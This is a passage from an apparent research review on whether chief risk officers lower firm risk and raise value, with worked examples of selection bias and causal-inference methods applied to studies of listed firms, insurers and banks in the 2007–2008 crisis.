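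Merriman reports that the firms that appointed CROs had, on average, less volatile returns and cash flows than other firms. But they were also much larger, and large firms tend to be steadier. Once the model allowed for size and other differences, more volatile firms were more likely to appoint a CRO. A researcher who compared CRO firms with all other listed firms might therefore credit CROs with stability that came from size. Comparing only firms of the same size might lead to the opposite mistake of blaming CROs for volatility that predated them.

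Ellul and Yerramilli describe the same difficulty among banks. A bank that plans to take big risks may build a strong risk function to handle them, which would make strong risk functions look dangerous. Or a cautious bank may both avoid risk and spend heavily on controlling it, which would make strong risk functions look more effective than they are. To see which was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at banks that had done badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis. In later years, those banks had weaker risk functions than others and did not strengthen them any faster. This fits the second explanation better, so simply comparing banks with strong and weak risk functions probably overstates how much strong ones reduce risk.

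### Two misleading comparisons

Suppose some firms have a volatility of 40% a year, and each appoints a CRO who cuts it to 36%. Other firms never appoint one and stay at 25%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that appoint a CRO | 40% | 36% | −4 |
| Firms that never do | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Difference | 15 | 11 | −4 |

A researcher who only sees the "after" column will report that firms with a CRO are 11 points riskier. The true effect is a reduction of 4 points. The mistake comes from the gap that existed beforehand:

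observed difference = true effect + difference that would have existed anyway

or 11 = −4 + 15. If the appointing firms had started at 20% instead and fallen to 16%, the same comparison would have shown them as 9 points safer and more than doubled the CRO's real achievement.

Comparing each firm with its own past gives the right answer here, but it can be badly wrong in other cases because firms often make changes after a bad year. *An Empirical Investigation of the Characteristics of Firms Adopting Enterprise Risk Management*, a 2007 draft by Pagach and Warr, reports that firms were more likely to appoint a CRO if their shares had been doing poorly.

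Suppose a firm's volatility is normally about 30%. In a terrible year it reaches 40%, and the board appoints a CRO. The next year it drops to 31%, as it would have done without the appointment. In a before-and-after comparison, the CRO appears to have reduced volatility by 9 percentage points, even though the appointment had no effect.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues tracked large banks that already had a CRO when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that overhauled American bank regulation, in July 2010. The banks' average daily volatility fell from 3.2% in 2005–2010 to 1.7% in the years after. Because these banks already had CROs, creating the post cannot explain the fall, much of which must reflect the end of the financial crisis. A bank that appointed its first CRO in 2010 would have seen its risk fall too, whatever the CRO did.

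### How researchers try to isolate the officer's effect

**Matching** pairs each firm that appoints a CRO with a similar firm that doesn't. In the first example, a researcher would look for firms that also had 40% volatility but no CRO. If those firms stayed at 40% while the firms with CROs fell to 36%, the difference would be the true effect of −4 percentage points. Matching can also account for the terrible year if the researcher finds firms without a CRO that had one too.

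The method assumes that firms matched on what researchers can see don't differ in unseen ways that affect risk. This is a strong assumption, since there must be some reason why one firm appointed a CRO and its match did not, perhaps that its directors were more worried. Good matches are also scarce. Liebenberg and Hoyt matched firms on industry and size to study who appoints CROs, but many of their firms were among the largest in their industries. The comparison firms had average assets of $59 billion, against $36 billion for the firms with a CRO.

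Researchers can also match on too much. If a CRO makes a bank safer by persuading it to hold more capital, a researcher who compares only banks with equal capital will miss that benefit. Matching on characteristics measured before the appointment avoids this.

**Fixed effects** compare each firm with itself over time and allow for what each year did to all firms. The model looks like this:

risk = firm's usual level + effect of the year + *b* × (1 if the firm has a CRO, 0 if not) + error

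The key number is *b*, the change in risk that goes with having a CRO. Anything about a firm that never changes, such as a lasting culture of caution, is counted in the firm's usual level of risk and so doesn't distort *b*. This works only if nothing else affecting the firm's risk changed when the CRO arrived. If a new chief executive closed the riskiest trading desk and appointed a CRO in the same month, *b* would include the effect of closing the desk. Ellul and Yerramilli, who use fixed effects for each bank, accept that a bank's appetite for risk may change over time and that this is very hard to separate from the effect of its risk function.

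**Instrumental variables** are one response to this problem. An instrument is something that pushes some firms towards having a CRO and has no other connection with their risk. For example, a consultant might happen to give a persuasive talk on CROs in one city and not in another. If 60% of firms in the first city later have a CRO, compared with 20% in the second, the talk led 40% of firms to have one. If average volatility is also 1.6 points lower in the first city, the CROs at those firms must have lowered volatility by an average of 1.6 ÷ 0.4 = 4 points. This is the effect for firms that a talk could sway, and it may differ for others.

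Ellul and Yerramilli's instrument for the strength of a bank's risk function was how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. They used this to predict the strength of the bank's own risk function from 2001 onwards, then checked whether the predicted strength was associated with lower risk. The method assumes that what similar banks did in 1998–2000 affected a bank's later risk only through its own risk function. They defend this assumption by noting that the measure excludes the bank itself, and that the causes of the 1998 crisis had little in common with those of the 2007–2008 crisis.

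The defence is reasonable but not conclusive. Banks of similar size often have similar customers and face similar rules, so something else they shared could have affected both the instrument and their later risk. Researchers cannot test for this directly with a single instrument, though they can test whether the instrument predicts strongly enough to be useful. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a benchmark score of 8.96 for this test. Their instrument scored 12.83 for the crisis years and 9.24 for the longer period, so the second result only just passed.

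**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in firms that got a CRO with the change over the same period in firms whose status stayed the same. In the first example it gives

(36 − 40) − (25 − 25) = −4

which is correct. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the appointments, risk in both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start at different levels. But if the appointing firms have just had a terrible year and the others haven't, the assumption fails. Comparing the firm that dropped from 40% to 31% with firms that stayed at 25% gives −9, the same wrong answer as before.

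A law requiring firms to appoint a CRO can help researchers measure the effect because firms no longer choose the timing themselves. Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act required banks with at least $50 billion of assets to have a CRO. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had to create the post with other large banks that already had a CRO. The law's other requirements applied to both groups, so their effects should largely cancel out. Because banks had several years to comply, the researchers excluded the years between the law's passage and each bank's appointment.

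This design is much better than a simple comparison, but only four banks had to create the post, against 19 that already had one. Average risk in the two groups was also similar before the financial crisis but rose more during it at the banks that already had a CRO, which could distort the results. Suppose both groups normally have 25% volatility, and a crisis lifts it to 45% at the banks with CROs and 35% at the others. If the others appoint CROs at the peak and both groups then return to 25%, volatility falls by 10 points at the banks with new CROs and by 20 points at the rest. Difference-in-differences would wrongly suggest that the new CROs raised risk by 10 points, even though they had no effect. Researchers can partly guard against this by repeating the analysis without the crisis years, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues did.

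**Regression discontinuity** compares banks just above and just below the size threshold. A bank with $51 billion of assets has to appoint a CRO and one with $49 billion doesn't, but the two are probably much alike. If risk drops sharply at $50 billion, the CRO may be the reason. The method assumes that banks can't choose which side of the threshold they are on and that nothing else changes there. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because a bank can limit its growth to stay under the threshold and the CRO requirement was part of a wider set of rules for large banks.

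The method also needs many firms close to the threshold. Berg had thousands of mortgage applications to compare on either side of a bank's approval cut-off. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found only two usable banks between $30 billion and $50 billion and one between $50 billion and $70 billion, so they gave up on the test for CROs.

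## Appointments at listed companies: risk, efficiency and share prices

Supervisors press banks to manage risk whether or not they have a CRO. Most companies outside finance face less of this pressure, so a CRO's contribution may be easier to see there. Some of these companies do appoint CROs. *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations* quotes United States Steel's annual report of February 2013, which lists a senior vice president and chief risk officer. But companies that are free to decide whether to appoint a CRO usually have a reason for their decision, which makes selection bias harder to rule out.

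### Lower risk and better operations

*The Impact of Chief Risk Officer Appointments on Firm Risk* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2022) reports the most favourable results. It examined 435 American listed companies between 2006 and 2016 and found that appointing a CRO reduced a firm's risk and made its operations more efficient.

The gain in efficiency is the more surprising result. A CRO can prevent wasteful disruptions, but Li and colleagues point out that strict controls can also create bureaucracy and costs that cancel the benefit. A manufacturer might lose two of its 50 working weeks each year to breakdowns and failed deliveries while still paying its staff. If a CRO prevented all of these losses, the manufacturer would get about 4% more output from the same inputs. If the extra checks slowed all its work by 1%, the gain would fall to about 3%. If they slowed it by 5%, the manufacturer would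 produce about 1% less than it did before.

Operational efficiency is how much output a firm gets from its inputs compared with the best performers in its industry. If a firm produces $400 million of goods with staff, materials and equipment from which the best firms would get $500 million, its efficiency is 80%. Nobody can observe the $500 million directly, so researchers estimate it from the accounts of other firms in the industry. One common method, stochastic frontier analysis, fits an equation such as

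ln(output) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(staff) + *b*₂ ln(materials) + *b*₃ ln(capital) + *v* − *u*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* and the *b*s describe what the best firms in the industry get from their inputs. The term *v* is luck, and *u* is the firm's own shortfall, which is never below zero. Efficiency is *e*^(−*u*), so a firm with a *u* of 0.223 is 80% efficient. The method separates luck from shortfall by assuming that luck scatters firms evenly above and below their expected output, while inefficiency only lowers output. Another method, data envelopment analysis, draws the frontier through the best firms in the data and counts the whole gap between a firm and the frontier as inefficiency, so a firm whose main plant burned down would be rated inefficient that year.

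A firm's score also depends on its competitors. If the firm in the example raises its output to $430 million with the same inputs, its score rises to 86%, unless the best firms have also improved. If they could by then produce $540 million with those inputs, its score stays at about 80%.

Neither method removes luck completely. Some of a firm's bad luck in a bad year will look like inefficiency, so its measured efficiency can rebound after it appoints a CRO, whatever the CRO does. Its volatility can fall for the same reason.

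### Where the gains were larger

Li and colleagues found that efficiency improved more when the CRO had more power in the top management team. We would expect this if some appointments are symbolic, since a CRO whom other executives can ignore shouldn't change how the firm works. The pattern also makes the overall result more believable, because a coincidence of timing would not obviously favour firms with powerful CROs. But well-run firms may both give their CRO more authority and improve faster for other reasons.

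Efficiency also rose more in industries where lawsuits are a serious threat and in those where conditions change quickly, so Li and colleagues conclude that firms in "litigious and dynamic environments" benefit more from a CRO. The likely reason is that these firms have more trouble to prevent. A drug maker that avoids a large lawsuit, for example, saves the legal costs and spares its managers years of distraction. However, fast-changing industries also have worse bad years and stronger recoveries. If firms there tend to appoint a CRO at a low point, their efficiency will also rebound more.

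The years 2006 to 2016 include the financial crisis, so some firms would have become safer even without a CRO. Following the same firms over time helps researchers allow for this, but not for other changes a firm made in the year it appointed a CRO. The study is therefore good evidence that risk fell and efficiency rose around appointments at many firms, but weaker evidence that the CROs were responsible.

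### Earlier hires with little to show

An earlier study of 106 firms that announced the hiring of a CRO found much less. Earnings became steadier at some of the firms, but little changed on most other measures, including financial performance, debt, growth and how hard the firm's assets were for outsiders to value. The researchers compared each firm's performance with its own past and allowed for how its industry was doing. They concluded that the results did not support the claim that ERM creates value, but noted that their tests may have been too weak to detect a benefit.

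To see why that caveat is important, suppose that CROs reduce earnings volatility by 10% on average, but other events make the change vary between firms with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but earnings do vary a lot for reasons unrelated to risk management. With 106 firms, the average change would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and the study would have only a 54% chance of finding a significant effect. With 435 firms, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the chance about 99%. The real difference between the two studies is probably smaller, since it depends on how many of the 435 firms appointed a CRO and when.

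Low statistical power can cause a study to miss a real effect, but it is not evidence that the effect exists. The drop in earnings volatility at some firms is weak evidence on its own, because a study that tests many outcomes will usually find a change in one or two of them by chance.

The studies also disagree partly because they use different measures. In a slump, a firm's profits may fall even as its operational efficiency gets closer to that of the best performers in its industry, so flat profits at the 106 firms don't contradict the efficiency gains that Li and colleagues found.

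The study of 106 firms also relied on hiring announcements, which can include replacements for earlier CROs, and this would make any effect look smaller. Timing may matter too, because firms that hired CROs early did so when few people had experience of the job. Neither study tests that explanation, and later appointments could equally have been less effective if more firms made them to satisfy regulators.

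Low power and diluted data are enough to explain the weak results on risk at the 106 firms, so the larger study deserves more weight. Its result still needs support from a design that handles selection better.

The study of 106 firms also found some evidence of lower risk among firms whose investors had welcomed the appointment. Investors may have recognized which firms were serious about reducing risk. But examining a subgroup after finding little overall makes a chance finding more likely, so this result is best taken as a reason to study how investors react.

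### How investors react to the announcement

If investors think a CRO will make a firm more valuable, its share price should rise when they hear about the appointment. Beasley, Pagach and Warr (2007), in *Information Conveyed in Hiring Announcements of Senior Executives*, tested this with an event study, which measures how far a share price departs from its usual pattern around a piece of news. They found 348 firms that announced hiring a senior risk executive between 1992 and 2003, and studied the 120 that remained after excluding private companies, foreign companies and those without enough data.

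For each firm, Beasley and colleagues used 210 trading days, ending about two months before the announcement, to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They also allowed for differences between large and small companies, and between companies with high and low share prices relative to their book value. Then they calculated

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted by the usual pattern

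for the day of the announcement and the day after, and added the two together. If a firm's shares rose 1.5% over the two days when the model predicted 1%, its abnormal return was 0.5%.

The average was −0.1%, not significantly different from zero. The table also gives the range that probably contains the true average, calculated from the spread of returns the authors report.

| Firms | Number | Average abnormal return | 95% range for the true average |
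|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | −0.1% | −0.7% to +0.5% |
| Financial services | 47 | +0.3% | −0.6% to +1.2% |
| All others | 73 | −0.3% | −1.1% to +0.5% |

These ranges cover a lot of money because half the firms had a market value above $3 billion. For a $3 billion firm, the range in the top row runs from a loss of about $20 million to a gain of about $14 million. If a CRO and staff cost $2 million a year indefinitely and investors require a 10% return, the cost alone would reduce the firm's value by $20 million. The study could easily have missed an effect of that size. It rules out a large average jump in share prices, but it can't show whether the typical CRO was worth the cost.

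Later papers have sometimes described the result as more positive than it was. For example, *Chief Risk Officers and Firm Value* (da Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2019) cites it as showing a positive reaction at non-financial firms, but the average reaction in that group was slightly negative. The group also included 15 insurers, so its average does not measure the reaction at companies outside finance alone.

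Investors do seem to react to some executive appointments. *An Empirical Investigation on the Appointments of Supply Chain and Operations Management* covers 681 announcements between 2000 and 2011. Share prices rose on the day, including when the post was newly created, and rose more for outsiders than for people promoted from within. The study had almost six times as many announcements as Beasley and colleagues, so it could detect smaller effects. Beasley and colleagues also could not separate new posts from existing ones, as this study did, so replacements may have pulled their average towards zero.

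A share price that barely moves when a firm announces a CRO could mean that investors expect nothing from the role. They may also have expected the appointment, in which case the price would have moved earlier. Or they may welcome better risk management but worry that the firm has discovered a problem that calls for it, and the two reactions cancel out.

### Why a safer firm may not be worth more

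A CRO could make a firm safer without raising its share price. As Beasley and colleagues explain, investors can protect themselves from trouble at one company by owning shares in many, because gains at some can offset losses at others. Such investors gain little from steadier results at a single company, and they pay for the staff who produce them.

Consider a firm that is expected to pay its shareholders $100 million a year indefinitely. If they require a 10% return, the firm is worth

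$100 million / 0.10 = $1 billion

A CRO and staff cost $3 million a year. If they only smooth the firm's results without raising the average, its risk falls, but its value also falls, to $970 million. If they also cut the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster from 2% to 1%, they save an average of $5 million a year, and the firm's value rises to $1.02 billion.

A CRO could also raise a firm's value by making its shares less sensitive to the whole market, because investors cannot avoid that risk by owning more companies. This sensitivity is called beta, and a share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall by 1.5% when the market falls by 1%. Beasley and colleagues calculated each firm's beta over the 250 trading days before the CRO's appointment and the 250 days after. Average beta rose by 0.04, and the spread of results implies a 95% range of about −0.03 to +0.12. This sample shows no sign that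 CROs reduced market risk within a year, though they may have reduced other kinds.

When a firm has a lot of debt, its shareholders can even lose from greater safety. Suppose a company owes $90 million, due next year, its assets are equally likely to do well or badly, and a CRO narrows the range of outcomes without changing the average.

| | Assets if things go well | Assets if things go badly | Average left for shareholders | Average paid to lenders |
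|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a CRO | $140 million | $60 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| With a CRO | $115 million | $85 million | $12.5 million | $87.5 million |

The company's total value is $100 million in both rows. But shareholders get whatever is left after the company repays its debt, and they owe nothing if it can't, so by making the company safer the CRO has halved the value of their shares and made the lenders better off. Judged by the share price, the appointment would look like a failure. This example goes against the idea that indebted firms have the most to gain from a CRO, although shareholders could recover some of the loss later if lenders charged the safer company less interest.

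### Which firms' investors were pleased

Beasley and colleagues also found that, among their 73 firms outside financial services, each additional dollar of liabilities per dollar of market value went with an abnormal return 0.4 percentage points lower. They had predicted the opposite, and suggested afterwards that shareholders of heavily indebted firms may not want less risk. Among the 47 financial firms, more debt went with a slightly better share-price reaction, but the model as a whole was not significant.

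The most consistent result was that firms with more cash relative to their liabilities had lower abnormal returns. A firm with plenty of cash can survive a bad year without help from a CRO, so its shareholders have less reason to pay for one. In the full sample, a firm with cash equal to 20% of its liabilities had an abnormal return about 0.4 percentage points lower than a similar firm with 10%. The link was also negative and significant in both subgroups.

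Outside financial services, share prices also reacted better to appointments at larger firms. A doubling of market value was associated with an abnormal return about 0.3 points higher, perhaps because a large firm can spread the cost of a risk function over more business. Share prices also reacted better at firms with more volatile earnings, but that result may depend on a few extreme cases. The median firm in the group scored 2 on the measure of volatility, and the highest scored 288.

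These patterns fit the theory that a CRO is most valuable to a firm that could get into financial trouble. But the evidence is only suggestive, since Beasley and colleagues tested seven characteristics in three overlapping samples, and the result for debt changed direction between samples. For some of the firms, they also compared financial statements from before and after the appointment and found no increase in what the firms disclosed about their risks. That counts against the idea that a CRO helps investors by explaining the firm's risks to them, at least through published accounts.

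Gupta, Prakash and Rangan (2012), in *Governance and Shareholder Response to Chief Risk Officer Appointments*, found that share prices were more likely to rise in response to an appointment if the firm had weak corporate governance, and especially if few of its directors came from outside. They suggest that shareholders saw the appointment as a sign of better governance to come. Prices also rose at firms with more tax risk and product risk.

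A CRO may be most useful where the board provides little oversight, but a CRO at such a firm depends on the same chief executive and directors whose weak oversight created the need. A jump in the share price over a day or two shows only investors' hopes, so Gupta and colleagues' result would be more convincing if these firms' risk later fell.

### Insurers with and without a risk officer

Studies of insurers compare firms' values over several years instead of measuring a reaction to the news. The usual measure is Tobin's Q:

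*Q* = (market value of shares + book value of liabilities) / book value of assets

If an insurer has assets of $10 billion and liabilities of $9 billion on its books, and its shares are worth $1.71 billion, its *Q* is 1.071, the average in the sample da Silva and colleagues studied. Because liabilities make up most of the total, a small change in *Q* can reflect a much larger percentage change in the value of the shares. If the insurer's *Q* fell to 1.05, its shares would have lost about 12% of their value.

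The findings on insurers conflict. Robert Hoyt and André Liebenberg, who also did the early study of who appoints CROs, published a paper on American insurers in 2011. They found that insurers with a CRO were worth significantly more, according to da Silva and colleagues. When da Silva and colleagues applied a similar method to 91 listed American insurers from 2009 to 2017, they found that insurers with a CRO were worth less than comparable insurers without one.

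The negative result is weaker than it looks, because it was significant only in a model designed to correct for selection. A simple comparison showed slightly higher values at insurers with a CRO, while a regression that allowed for size, debt, profitability and other characteristics gave a negative estimate. Neither result was significant.

That model estimates two equations together, one predicting which insurers have a CRO and the other predicting an insurer's value. It works best with an instrument, like the consultant's talk in the earlier example. In this study, all eight characteristics that predict having a CRO also appear in the equation for value, so none can serve as an instrument. The correction therefore relies on assumptions about how the errors are distributed, which are hard to check.

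Da Silva and colleagues may not have needed to estimate the two equations jointly. They report that a test did not reject the hypothesis that the errors in the two equations were unrelated, but then say that the test supports joint estimation. These statements conflict, because if the errors are unrelated, the simpler regression is adequate. The result of that regression was not significant.

Da Silva and colleagues also matched insurers on size, debt and sales growth, and again found lower values at those with a CRO. But the matching did not account for other differences, such as the larger boards and higher institutional ownership of insurers with a CRO. The study also counted people with titles such as "risk manager" and "director of risk" as CROs, so some may have been specialists well below the top of the firm.

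The two findings could both be right if different kinds of insurers appointed CROs over time. Early on, insurers may have appointed them because they expected to benefit. After the financial crisis, regulators put more pressure on insurers to formalize their risk management, and the share of insurers in the sample with a CRO rose from 23% in 2009 to 46% in 2017. More of the insurers that appointed CROs later may have had little to gain. Differences in definitions and models could explain the conflict just as well.

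### Rank, pay and value

Da Silva and colleagues also compared 34 insurers that had a CRO and found that those whose CRO was a senior executive were worth less. Li and colleagues had found that more powerful CROs brought larger gains in efficiency. Both findings could be true, because a senior CRO might make operations more efficient but also turn down profitable risks that shareholders would have liked. With only 34 insurers, the negative link could also come from a few troubled ones that promoted their CRO in response. Whether the CRO reported to the board or to an executive made no significant difference to value.

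Insurers tended to have higher value if they involved the CRO in the yearly review of senior executives' pay, or if they paid the CRO partly in shares or share options. Involving the CRO in the review might help if it stops the insurer from rewarding reckless growth. But the information on both practices came mainly from what insurers chose to disclose, and insurers that explain their pay policies in detail may simply be better run.

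The result on share-based pay shows why value and risk need separate tests. Shares and options give CROs a stake in the firm's profits and may make them more willing to accept risks that pay off for shareholders, like the risk manager in Landier and colleagues' model who shares in the gains. Da Silva and colleagues did not test whether insurers that gave their CROs share-based pay were safer. In their data, insurers whose shares moved more with the market were also worth more, so higher value does not indicate lower risk.

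## Banks in the 2007–2008 crisis: rank, pay and reporting line

A CRO who prevents large losses makes little visible difference in a calm year. In 2007 and 2008 most American banks were in trouble at once, so researchers could compare their losses with how each had organized its risk function beforehand. Almost every large bank had a CRO by then, so the researchers used rank, pay and reporting line as proxies for the CRO's authority.

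### Scoring the risk function

Ellul and Yerramilli read the annual reports and shareholder documents of their 72 bank holding companies, which held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007. For each bank and year, they recorded six things. Four concern the CRO:

- whether the bank has one
- whether the CRO is an executive officer
- whether the CRO is among the five highest-paid executives
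- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay

The other two concern the board committee that oversees risk:

- whether at least one of its independent directors has experience in banking or finance
- whether it met more often that year than the average committee in the sample

The risk management index (RMI) combines all six into one score:

RMI = *w*₁ × (has a CRO) + *w*₂ × (CRO is an executive officer) + … + *w*₆ × (committee meets often)

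Ellul and Yerramilli set the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₆, each year using principal component analysis. This standard method puts the six variables on a common scale, then finds the weights that spread the banks' scores out as much as possible. Variables that tend to go together get large weights, and a variable unrelated to the others gets a small one. For example, if the banks that make their CRO an executive officer are mostly the ones that also pay the CRO well, both variables will count heavily. The first variable, whether a bank has a CRO, stopped mattering once every bank had one.

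The method sets the weights without using any measure of how risky the banks are, so researchers can't pick the weights that give the result they want. But the weights then depend on which features tend to occur together, and these may not be the features that prevent losses.

Wells Fargo's average score for 2005 and 2006 was 1.27, JPMorgan Chase's was 1.18 and Citigroup's was 0.48. The average bank scored about 0.67. Wachovia scored above average, at 0.83, but still came close to failing in 2008 and had to sell itself to Wells Fargo.

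The pay variable is weaker than it sounds because American companies only have to disclose what their five highest-paid executives earn, and most CROs were not among them. For these CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth-highest-paid executive. If a bank had no CRO, they used the finance chief's pay where they could. They argue that this gives banks with weak CROs too high a score and so makes an effect harder to find, and their results became stronger when they scored banks without a CRO as zero. But these substitutions also mean that, for most banks, the variable measures how far the chief executive's pay exceeds everyone else's. A less dominant chief executive would raise a bank's score even if its CRO had no influence, and might also lead the bank to take fewer risks.

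### High-scoring banks in the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's score for 2005–2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008, controlling for its size, profitability, capital, bad loans, deposits and lending in 2006. The last column of the table uses their estimates to show the difference associated with a 0.28-point higher RMI, which is one standard deviation in their full sample.

| Result in 2007–2008 | Estimated effect of one point of RMI | Difference for 0.28 points |
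|---|---|---|
| Tail risk | −0.029 | 0.8 percentage points lower |
| Bad loans as a share of assets | −0.019 | 0.5 percentage points lower |
| Profit as a share of assets | +0.017 | 0.5 percentage points higher |
| Annual share return | +0.330 | 9 percentage points higher |

All four links are statistically significant. The gap between Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase is 0.70 points. Based on the first row, if the banks were otherwise alike, JPMorgan Chase's average loss on its worst trading days would be 2 percentage points smaller than Citigroup's.

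The paper expresses these effects as percentages of the average, which is easy to misread. An RMI one standard deviation higher went with a "41.58% higher annual return", meaning 41.58% of the average return of roughly −22%, or the 9 points in the table. In the same terms, tail risk was about 11% lower and profit 89% higher. The profit figure looks large only because the average bank earned just 0.5% or so of its assets a year.

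Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these estimates. With two years of data, they can't separate the effect of the risk function from lasting differences between banks, and the links were weaker outside the crisis.

It is also unclear what the high-scoring banks did differently. Ellul and Yerramilli's July 2010 draft reported that these banks held fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities, those that no government-sponsored company had issued or guaranteed. In the later version, the link was no longer significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many of these securities. They found no significant link with derivatives trading either. The difference in bad loans remained, so the high-scoring banks may have gained more from careful lending than from avoiding the securities at the centre of the crisis.

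The sample left out investment banks, which don't file the same reports. As a check, Ellul and Yerramilli scored ten investment firms, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, and added them to the data. Firms with higher scores still had lower tail risk and better share returns during the crisis.

### The record from 1995 to 2010

Over the whole period, a bank's RMI in one year had almost no correlation with its tail risk in the next (−0.03). Large banks tended to have both higher RMIs and higher tail risk, which hid any benefit. When Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size and other characteristics, an RMI one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4% lower, which would reduce the average from 4.7% to about 4.4%.

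Ellul and Yerramilli then used fixed effects to compare each bank with itself over time. The estimated effect grew to 13.2%, which would take tail risk from 4.7% to 4.1%. This comparison is more convincing, and it suggests that a bank that transformed its risk function might have become noticeably safer, but few banks in the data did so. In a separate calculation, the bank's identity, the year and a few facts about its finances and governance accounted for 95% of the variation in RMI. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 0.06 points, and they estimate that an increase of that typical size goes with a fall in tail risk of only about 0.1 percentage points.

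Stronger risk functions didn't appear to reduce the banks' profits. A one-standard-deviation higher RMI was associated with annual profit of about 1.24% of assets instead of 1.07%. Higher RMI was also associated with better share returns during the crisis, but there was no significant link in other years.

That pattern would make a CRO's job harder in good times. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) consider a hypothetical CRO who saw the dangers before 2007 and got the bank to cut its risks. The bank would have earned less than its rivals while the boom lasted, and its executives would have had to explain this to investors.

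### The officer or the board committee?

The RMI combines facts about the CRO with facts about a board committee, so a link between the index and lower risk could come from either. Ellul and Yerramilli tested this by replacing the index with two separate measures, the CRO's relative pay and the quality of board oversight (the average of the two committee variables).

During the crisis, higher relative pay for the CRO was associated with higher profits. Lower tail risk, a smaller share of bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with an experienced and active committee. Over 1995–2010, only the CRO's pay was significantly associated with tail risk in comparisons between banks. In comparisons of the same bank over time, neither the CRO's pay nor the committee's experience and activity was significantly associated with it.

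Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that each measure captures only part of a risk function's strength and that the full index includes something that both leave out. They may be right, since neither measure includes whether the CRO is an executive officer. But the result weakens the case that a powerful CRO was what protected banks in the crisis. The index would be of little help to a board deciding whether to promote its CRO or find better directors for its risk committee.

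There is also some evidence on pay from mortgage lenders. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied subprime loans in a market where lenders make mortgages to sell them on, and so have less reason to care whether borrowers repay. They mainly found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. Ellul and Yerramilli cite the paper for another result, that mortgage default rates were lower at lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the five highest-paid executives' total pay.

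Like Berg's study of loan approvals, this study looks at decisions that risk staff can directly affect, which makes it more informative than a share price. But Ellul and Yerramilli describe the measure once as the risk manager's pay and once as a gauge of the chief financial officer's power. If it was the chief financial officer's pay, the result has little to do with CROs. Even if it was the risk manager's, lenders that pay their risk managers well may be choosier about borrowers for other reasons.

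### A seat among the executives

Aebi and colleagues studied a wider sample of 372 American commercial banks and savings institutions, half of them with assets below $1.3 billion. They recorded each bank's governance in 2006, then measured how its shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank's shares lost 38% of their value.

In 2006, 47 of the banks had a CRO on the executive board, the group of top managers. Their shares lost 38.5% on average, against 37.9% at the other banks. Aebi and colleagues still found no significant effect after allowing for other differences between the banks. For the full sample, they estimated that a CRO on the executive board lowered the return by 2 percentage points, with a 95% range from 14 points lower to 9 points higher. The data therefore rule out a very large benefit but not a moderate one.

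Aebi and colleagues report that banks with a CRO on the executive board had a higher return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) than other banks, 12.3% against 10.7%, but this comparison seems to describe the banks before the crisis. The two figures average out to 10.9% across the sample, which is what the banks earned in 2006. During the crisis they earned 8.4%.

Kirschenmann (2011), who discussed the study at a conference, sums up this result in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* as showing that simply having a CRO made no difference. However, Aebi and colleagues counted a bank as having a CRO only if the CRO sat on the executive board, so they grouped banks with more junior CROs with banks that had none. Their result is therefore about rank, and it seems to conflict with the RMI, which treats executive rank as a strength.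 The two studies could both be right, because Aebi and colleagues studied many more small banks, where a CRO may have less to do.

### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

The best-known finding in Aebi and colleagues' paper, about the reporting line, comes from a much smaller sample. Few small banks publish such details, so the researchers looked only at larger banks and got complete information on 85. The CRO reported directly to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief.

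Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average, so $100 invested in July 2007 was worth $74 at the end of 2008. Suppose a bank with no CRO reporting to either the board or the chief executive had this average return. The study estimates that $100 invested in an otherwise similar bank would have become $98 if its CRO reported to the board, and $46 if its CRO reported to the chief executive. Return on equity showed the same pattern.

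In the study by Aebi and colleagues, the banks that performed worst had CROs who reported to the chief executive. Low rank does not explain this, because 11 of the 13 CROs sat on the executive board. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive wants growth and a CRO wants to limit the risks taken to achieve it, so a CRO who reports to the chief executive may not get a proper hearing. Reporting to the chief executive is now the most common arrangement in American finance, according to the AICPA and NC State survey.

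Thirteen banks are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95% range for reporting to the board runs from 7 to 41 percentage points better, and for reporting to the chief executive from almost no difference to 55 points worse. In a group of seven, one bank that does 70 points better for unrelated reasons raises the average by 10 points. Kirschenmann asked how large the effects were in practical terms, and they are large enough to raise doubt, because a change in one line of the organization chart is unlikely to be worth half the value of a bank's shares. Luck or some other difference between these banks probably accounts for much of the gap. For instance, a board that insists on hearing from the CRO directly may also be more alert in general.

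How often the board's risk committee met also seemed to matter. Among the 85 banks, having a committee was associated with a return 31 points lower, but each meeting in the year was associated with a return about 5 points higher. Banks with a committee therefore did better than those without only if it met about seven times a year or more, and the average was about four. Kirschenmann objected to recording zero meetings for banks without a committee, and suggested studying only banks that had one. Still, Ellul and Yerramilli also found evidence in favour of active committees, using a different sample and a more direct measure of risk.

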